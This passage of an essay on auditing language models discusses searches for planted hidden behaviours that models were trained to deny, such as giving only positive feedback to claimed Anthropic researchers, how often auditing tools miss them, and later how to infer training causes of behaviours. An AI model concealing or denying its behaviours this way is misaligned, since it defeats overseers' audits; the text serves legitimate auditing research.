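A model's tendency to give way to users usually shows over several turns of argument, which Petri's conversations provide but the agent's own short questions often did not. The default scenarios are mostly about high-stakes sabotage, and Sheshadri and colleagues point out that the scenarios' designers never meant them to cover every kind of concerning behaviour. An auditor who used only these scenarios could have reported nothing concerning about a model with strong and unusual views about animals.

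This comparison doesn't cleanly separate fixed from adaptive testing, because Petri started from fixed scenarios but adapted its conversations to the replies, and the agent could still ask its own questions. When the agent read the transcript summaries, it questioned the target about a third as often as when it had chat alone, and in half of the runs with summaries it asked about ideas from the transcripts, such as self-preservation. Some of the loss on animal welfare therefore came from distraction. An auditor who begins with a standard set of scenarios may likewise keep looking for the behaviours those scenarios cover.

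The best tool raised the success rate to 58.0 per cent. It had a second language model write 20 or 100 varied openings, which the target then continued without the usual chat format. When the agent had to write the openings itself, it did no better than with chat alone, and in two-thirds of those runs it never used the tool. The gain therefore seems to have come largely from the automatic supply of varied prompts. However, many outside auditors could not use this tool in its current form, because few commercial endpoints let a customer drop the chat format.

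The 58 per cent success rate is also an average of very different results. On models trained with documents, the tool succeeded in 87 or 83 per cent of runs, depending on how the researchers had trained the denial. On models trained with conversations, its success rate was only about 31 per cent, calculated from the published figures. For the hardest group, which learned from conversations and had the stronger training in denial, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. Tools that read the models' internals did worse on average than the best prompting tools.

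One behaviour closely resembles Srivastava's triggers. The model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally, so an auditor who never claimed to work there would see nothing odd. The agent rarely found this through chat, but another tool made the model write the *user's* next message, and the invented users kept saying they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed this up and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. In Srivastava's worst case, the model's output would have contained no such clue.

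### How might natural behaviours differ?

Planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones. Each came from a short, separate round of training on a single theme, and Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that such training leaves a small, readable trace inside a model. Each can also be described in one sentence, which made it possible to score the agent's guesses. A tendency that a model picked up gradually from millions of examples could be more diffuse, and two auditors might describe it differently.

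In other respects the planted behaviours were harder to find, because the targets had been specially trained to deny them, which isn't true of most natural faults, such as agreeing too readily. The results also rest largely on one underlying model and an investigator that is fairly weak by the standards of late 2026. Every target had a planted behaviour and the agent always had to offer ten guesses, so the success rates don't measure how often the agent would report a planted behaviour in a model that had none. Nor do they show that a similar search of a commercial model would find 58 per cent of its faults.

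### Repeating a test or searching for failures

With a fixed probe set, an auditor can ask two models the same questions, repeat those questions next year, and give them to someone else to use. If the auditor drew the probes at random from a defined population, the set also supports a 3/n bound for that population. But it contains only what its designers thought of.

An adaptive search can follow up on clues, so it tends to find more than a fixed set of probes, but it is much harder to repeat. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) gave automated auditors the same behaviours to investigate in coding agents but varied the background material, such as transcripts of the target on a related benchmark. It reports that what these auditors elicit can depend on the context they receive. Two searches could therefore produce different results for a model that hadn't changed. To make a search repeatable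 at all, the people running it have to record the automated auditor's model version, instructions, tools, background material and budget, and run the search several times.

The number of failures found in a search isn't a failure rate. If an investigator tries 5,000 increasingly contrived prompts and one works, the result doesn't show how often customers will encounter the behaviour. Jones and colleagues warn that optimising for a behaviour can turn up cases too rare ever to occur in practice, and can also miss common ones by searching in the wrong place. Some methods narrow the search before it starts. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a way to expose a hidden behaviour by briefly training the model on similar examples. The auditor needs a dataset for each suspected behaviour, and the paper acknowledges that it doesn't establish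 how often the method misses a hidden behaviour.

Adaptive testing can also reduce the number of queries needed to measure a behaviour. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) presents a method for estimating how differently a model treats different groups of people. The method expresses this difference as a single number and uses a smaller stand-in model to help choose queries that reduce uncertainty about it. It works best when the stand-in resembles the model under audit, and the auditor still has to decide beforehand which number to estimate.

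### Using both

AuditBench shows, partly by accident, how the two approaches can work together. Sheshadri and colleagues scanned 11,060 transcripts of the agent's investigations for behaviours they had not planted. They found that some models, after finishing a reply, went on to write the user's next message. This fault appeared in 20.3 per cent of the sampled transcripts. They traced it to an error in one of the two kinds of denial training, where about 11 per cent of the examples had a user's message in place of the model's reply.

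Repeating the search that found the fault couldn't show whether a repair had worked, because a new search would have used different prompts. The researchers therefore used a fixed set of 20 prompts, ten from conversations that had set off the fault and ten on unrelated topics. They collected 200 replies to each prompt before and after retraining the worst-affected model. The share of flagged replies fell from 66.3 to 0.6 per cent, and the researchers judged the remaining flags to be false alarms. They had chosen the prompts partly because they caused the fault, so the 66.3 per cent figure is a poor guide to how often it occurs in ordinary use.

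An auditor can do the same routinely. When a search finds a failure, the auditor writes a template around it, varies the seemingly incidental details, and measures how often the model fails on new instances. The auditor then adds the template to the fixed set for future audits, leaving the original probes unchanged so that scores remain comparable from year to year. As with any probe set, some of the new instances should stay private.

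If an auditor searches only model A for failures and then tests models A and B on the resulting probes, A will look worse even if the two are equally reliable, because every probe was chosen for a failure by A. Testing on fresh instances doesn't remove this bias, although it does correct for failures found by luck. The auditor should search both models with the same budget and test both on the combined set of probes.

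The 3/n bound doesn't apply to a search that finds nothing, because the search's prompts aren't a random sample of anything. The auditor can still estimate how often the search finds hidden behaviours by running it on models with planted ones. Suppose the auditor starts with a 20 per cent estimate of the chance that a model has a hidden behaviour of the kind planted in AuditBench, and that the search never raises a false alarm. If the search finds 58 per cent of such behaviours, a clean result lowers the chance to about 10 per cent. For models like the hardest group, where the average success rate over all the tools was 22 per cent, it lowers the chance only to about 16 per cent. Repeating the search helps less than those rates suggest, because if the agent misses a behaviour once, it is likely to miss it again. With ordinary chat, the agent found one model's bias against AI regulation in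 only one of its 16 runs.

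## Can an outside audit show why a model behaves as it does?

Suppose a search finds that the delivery firm's model invents a depot whenever a handover is missing. The firm will want to know why. If it is asking what in the request triggers the invention, an auditor can usually find out through an ordinary endpoint. It may instead be asking what in the model's training produced the tendency. Auditors often explain a result by the training data, the architecture (the design of the neural network), the model's size or its later tuning, but scores from finished models rarely support any of these explanations.

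### Causes in the prompt

The auditor controls the prompt, so they can change one feature, keep the rest the same and see whether the answers change. In the marble example, the model got 17 of 200 problems wrong, and one possible cause was the word "back". To test this, the auditor generates 200 new problems, since some of the original errors were probably due to chance, and writes each in two versions, "Omar gives 5 back" and "Omar returns 5". If the model gets 17 wrong with "back" and three with "returns", the wording caused most of the errors. If it gets about 17 wrong either way, the auditor can test another possible cause, such as the number of times the marbles change hands.

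Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, used a test that varies only the amount of unrelated Wikipedia text in the prompt. The prompt gives five people's birth years, with the unrelated text between the statements, and asks for the first person's. Without that text, all 24 model configurations scored at least 99.1 per cent. With 2,000 tokens of it, one model with 8 billion parameters scored 68.2 per cent, so the added text caused the failures. A further test with meaningless filler could show whether the text's length or its content caused them.

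Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, accept such experiments on closed models only in principle. The provider may change the service between runs, and a hidden system prompt, a filter or a web search may affect an answer more than the language model does. Both problems are less serious when the auditor compares two versions of a prompt. If the auditor alternates between the versions, a change to the service partway through will affect both about equally. Any hidden system prompt is also the same for both, although a different one might change the result. The auditor can then conclude that the word "back" causes errors in this service, but why the model misreads the word is a question about its training.

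### What it means for training to cause a behaviour

König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, define such causes by an experiment that hardly anyone can afford. The training recipe, ψ, is everything the developer controls, including the architecture, the data and the random seeds. A treatment, a, is a change to the recipe, such as adding more program code to the data. The outcome, y, could be the score on the box task. The effect of the change is

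> τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ]

Here y(a) is the outcome with the change, y(∅) is the outcome without it, and E is the average over the random variation in training. To measure the effect directly, a developer would train many models with the change and many without it. If the models trained with extra code averaged 84 per cent on the boxes and the others 79 per cent, the effect would be five percentage points for that training recipe, but it could be different for another. An auditor who has only the finished model can measure only one of the two outcomes.

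König and colleagues use four kinds of validity from the social sciences to judge studies that try to estimate such an effect more cheaply. For the claim that extra code makes models better at following references, they would be:

- Statistical validity: is the estimate reliable, given how few models there are? With two models on each side, a five-point gap could easily be luck.
- Internal validity: does the gap reflect a cause? Developers who use more code may also choose the rest of their data more carefully.
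- External validity: does the effect hold for the recipe in question? Extra code might help a small model and make no difference to a large commercial one.
- Construct validity: do the change and the outcome match the claim? Fine-tuning a finished model on code is a different change from including code throughout pre-training.

### Why finished models make poor experiments

In a proper experiment, the researcher decides which models get the change, but with finished models, developers have already made that decision, usually while changing many other things. König and colleagues' main example of a confounder, a variable that influences both the suspected cause and the outcome, is calendar time. Newer model families have newer architectures and need much less computation to reach a given benchmark score. The architectures may not explain the improvement, because over the same years developers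 have increasingly tuned their training data to resemble benchmark tasks. Newer architectures would therefore be associated with higher scores even if they contributed nothing.

An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose that every model trained on benchmark-like data scores 80 per cent and every other model scores 60, whatever its architecture:

| Architecture | Models with benchmark-like data | Models without it | Average score |
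|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 2 | 8 | 64% |
| New | 8 | 2 | 76% |

The new architecture appears to add 12 points, but its true effect is zero. Giving each model more questions would only make the 12-point estimate more precise. An auditor who knew which models had trained on benchmark-like data could compare the architectures separately among those models and among the rest, and would find no difference. But developers of open-weight models commonly omit the details of their training data, and developers of proprietary models often keep even the number of parameters secret.

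Developers have good methods for this kind of tuning. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), for example, ranks pre-training documents by how closely they resemble benchmark examples. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call any use of knowledge about an evaluation during training "training on the test task". They don't consider this malpractice, though they do consider it malpractice to train on the test questions themselves.

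Newer models had seemed to make better use of computation on MMLU. To control for how much each model had already trained for the task, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned old and new models on relevant data before testing them, and found that both followed the same trend. This is good evidence against crediting newer architectures with the MMLU gains. König and colleagues caution that the adjusted scores measure how well a model adapts to the task, which is slightly different from what the original scores measure. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that the choice of tuning data matters too, because tuning one base model on different reasoning datasets can give substantially different scores.

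Selective publication can also mislead an auditor. König and colleagues cite evidence that some companies test many variants of a model privately and publish only the best score. Those companies' training choices then look better partly because they tested more variants.

Even a careful comparison of public models can't remove these problems. In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) collected 92 base models with between 11 million and 110 billion parameters, and fitted a program to predict benchmark scores from a model's features. Including details of design and data made the prediction error 3 to 28 per cent lower than using only the number of parameters and training tokens. Models whose data contained 15 to 25 per cent code seemed to offer the best balance of performance on programming and language tasks. Many developers had not published their data, so Liu and colleagues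 generated thousands of texts from each model with an empty prompt and used the kinds of text produced as a clue to its training data.

Liu and colleagues then trained 460-million-parameter models with different shares of code in the training data, and the results largely agreed with the earlier comparison. This makes the finding about code more credible than a correlation alone would. They still describe their main analysis as observational and say that causal claims require experiments.

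### Cheaper substitutes for the full experiment

König and colleagues examine three main ways to avoid training many large models, each with its own weaknesses:

| Strategy | Main advantage | Main threats to validity |
|---|---|---|
| Train small stand-in models | The researcher controls the change, so a difference between the models reflects a cause | External: the effect may differ in larger models or under other recipes |
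| Compare public models | The models are the actual size of interest, and somebody else has paid for the training | Internal: confounding and selective publication. Also statistical, because few models are well documented, and external, because the effect may vary between model families |
| Use variation within one training run | One run can supply thousands of cases | Internal: training on one item can change how the model handles another. External: an average over items may not apply to any particular item |

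Researchers can sometimes learn why a model behaves as it does from variation within a single training run, without training anything themselves. A model's vocabulary typically contains the most frequent word pieces, up to an arbitrary cutoff. Pieces that just miss the cutoff are nearly as common as those that just make it, but don't get their own token. König and colleagues describe a study that compared a model's behaviour on the two groups to estimate the effect of having a token. An auditor could do the same with an open-weight model, but few questions about training involve such a cutoff.

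### What controlled training can show

Allen-Zhu trained 64 models from scratch, with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, on 1 to 2 trillion tokens of text. Sixteen of these models were trained in pairs to test Canon layers, which let the network directly mix information from each token with information from the three before it. Each pair had an ordinary Transformer, the standard architecture for language models, and a Transformer with Canon layers, both trained on the same data in the same order and with the same random seed.

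In all four combinations of model size and training length, the worst run with Canon layers had a higher average score across 13 benchmarks than the best run without them. At 8 billion parameters, the models with Canon layers reached the same MMLU accuracy with about 30 per cent fewer training tokens. The models with and without Canon layers were trained on the same data, so differences in data can't explain these results. But the models with Canon layers also encoded token positions differently, so the gain reflects the combined effect of both changes.

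The matched runs also help to explain the birth-year failures. The model that scored 68.2 per cent was a linear model, which compresses the text it has read into a memory of fixed size. A Transformer of the same size, which keeps every earlier token available, scored 98.2 per cent on the same test, although its benchmark average was slightly lower. An outside auditor could have found that background text harms one model much more than the other. But attributing that difference to the architecture is justified only because the two models were trained on the same text. Allen-Zhu notes that the remaining differences in training, such as more frequent updates, should have favoured the linear model.

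Such experiments are expensive, at roughly $100,000 for each of the 8-billion-parameter runs. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) reduced the cost by fitting ten experiments into one run. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens and changed only 1.8 per cent of the data. In one experiment, they inserted benchmark questions with their correct answers. Repeating them four times inflated the model's accuracy by about one percentage point, and repeating them 144 times inflated it by 19.

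Another experiment replaced 0.09 per cent of the training text with generated school mathematics problems. The model became significantly better at such problems than a matching model trained without them, and it improved slightly even on problems with more steps than any in its training data. A small amount of training on similar problems can therefore raise a model's score.

The ten experiments share a model, so one could affect the results of another. Bordt and Pawelczyk tested for this and found the interactions negligible. They also reproduced the findings of five earlier studies that had used separate runs.

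A common reply is that small controlled models may not behave like large commercial ones. Allen-Zhu describes even the 8-billion-parameter runs as "far below frontier scale", and the largest model that Bordt and Pawelczyk trained had 2.7 billion parameters. Predictions from small models have a mixed record. König and colleagues cite a developer that accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from runs that used a thousandth of the computation, but also several cases where predictions failed once the mix of training data changed. Wang, Wu and Lyu (2025) found in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* that minor changes to the training settings could reverse which data looked better in a small experiment. A lower learning rate, which makes each update to the weights smaller, brought the results of small experiments much closer to those of large ones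 across 23 data mixtures.

The results for Canon layers give a reason to distrust small experiments that find no effect. In an earlier study of models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, the layers' benefit was generally smaller than the variation between random seeds. The benefit became visible in the later study, which used more and better text, but Allen-Zhu can't say which change made the difference.

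An effect that holds at every model size may still not explain a particular commercial model's behavior. Bordt and Pawelczyk showed that leaked questions raise scores, but to attribute a high score to leakage, an auditor also needs evidence that the developer's training data contained the questions. For a closed model, the developer usually holds that evidence.

### Base and tuned pairs

When a developer publishes both a base model and the instruction-tuned model made from it, the auditor can test the two on the same tasks. If the base model already invents depots, the later tuning didn't create the tendency. If only the tuned model invents them, and the auditor has given the base model suitable worked examples, the tuning is the likely cause, though the comparison doesn't show which part of it was responsible. The auditor also can't assume that the base model wasn't trained on the test.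 *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that recent base models reproduce complete benchmark questions and reference answers that weren't in their prompts.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, studied both public pairs and models they had tuned themselves. They looked at two faults, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes) and getting stuck in repetition. For each, they identified a small set of units in the network whose activity distinguished faulty replies from others.

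Wang and colleagues compared ten public pairs of base and tuned models for repetition. On one measure of how clearly the units separated repetitive text from other text, the tuned model scored higher than its base model in five pairs and lower in the other five. They warn that the comparison is "not a controlled training intervention". The developers may have combined training on sample responses, training on preferences, data filtering and other steps that they never documented, so the mixed result can't be attributed to any of them.

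In the controlled part of the study, the researchers trained every version from the same base model, Llama-3.1-8B, and prepared the data for each fault in the same way. One version learned from sample responses (supervised fine-tuning), another from pairs of better and worse responses (direct preference optimisation, or DPO), and a third from supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. The researchers then measured how much the internal pattern associated with each fault still overlapped with the base model's, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (the same pattern). The overlap averaged 0.745 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.939 after DPO. Applying DPO after supervised fine-tuning did not restore the original pattern.

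The public pairs could not have separated the two methods this way. But the controlled experiment used only one base model, and the training runs differed in length, so part of the gap may come from the amount of training rather than the method. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge they haven't established how DPO changes behaviour while leaving the pattern largely intact.

### Open data and saved checkpoints

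The developers of a few models, including OLMo and Pythia, publish their training data, code and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). An auditor can then search the data for a suspected cause. If a thorough search finds no records with invented depots, the model probably didn't learn to invent depots by copying such records, although searches can miss reworded examples. Finding thousands would make them a plausible cause, but someone would have to train a model without them to confirm it. Michaelov and colleagues add that training several models the same way with different random seeds allows stronger conclusions, because it shows how much a behaviour varies by chance.

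Checkpoints show roughly when a behaviour appeared. This can rule out some causes, since a model can't have learned a habit from data it hadn't yet seen. Checkpoints also make some experiments practical. *How2Everything* (2026), a benchmark of practical instructions, applied the same post-training to different checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B to test whether post-training raised scores merely by teaching the model the expected format. If so, early checkpoints should have gained about as much as late ones, but the gains depended on how far pre-training had progressed.

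An auditor can also continue training from a checkpoint, once with the suspected data and once without. This takes much less compute than training from scratch, but it may measure a different effect. König and colleagues give the example of privacy researchers, who often fine-tune a model on the same documents several times to see how much private text it will output. This exaggerates the risk, because a model tends to forget documents that appeared only once, early in pre-training.

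Usually, only the developer can retrain a closed model to test whether particular data caused a behavior. An auditor embedded in the company could ask the developer to repeat one stage of the tuning without the suspected data. The auditor could then give both versions of the model the same probes.
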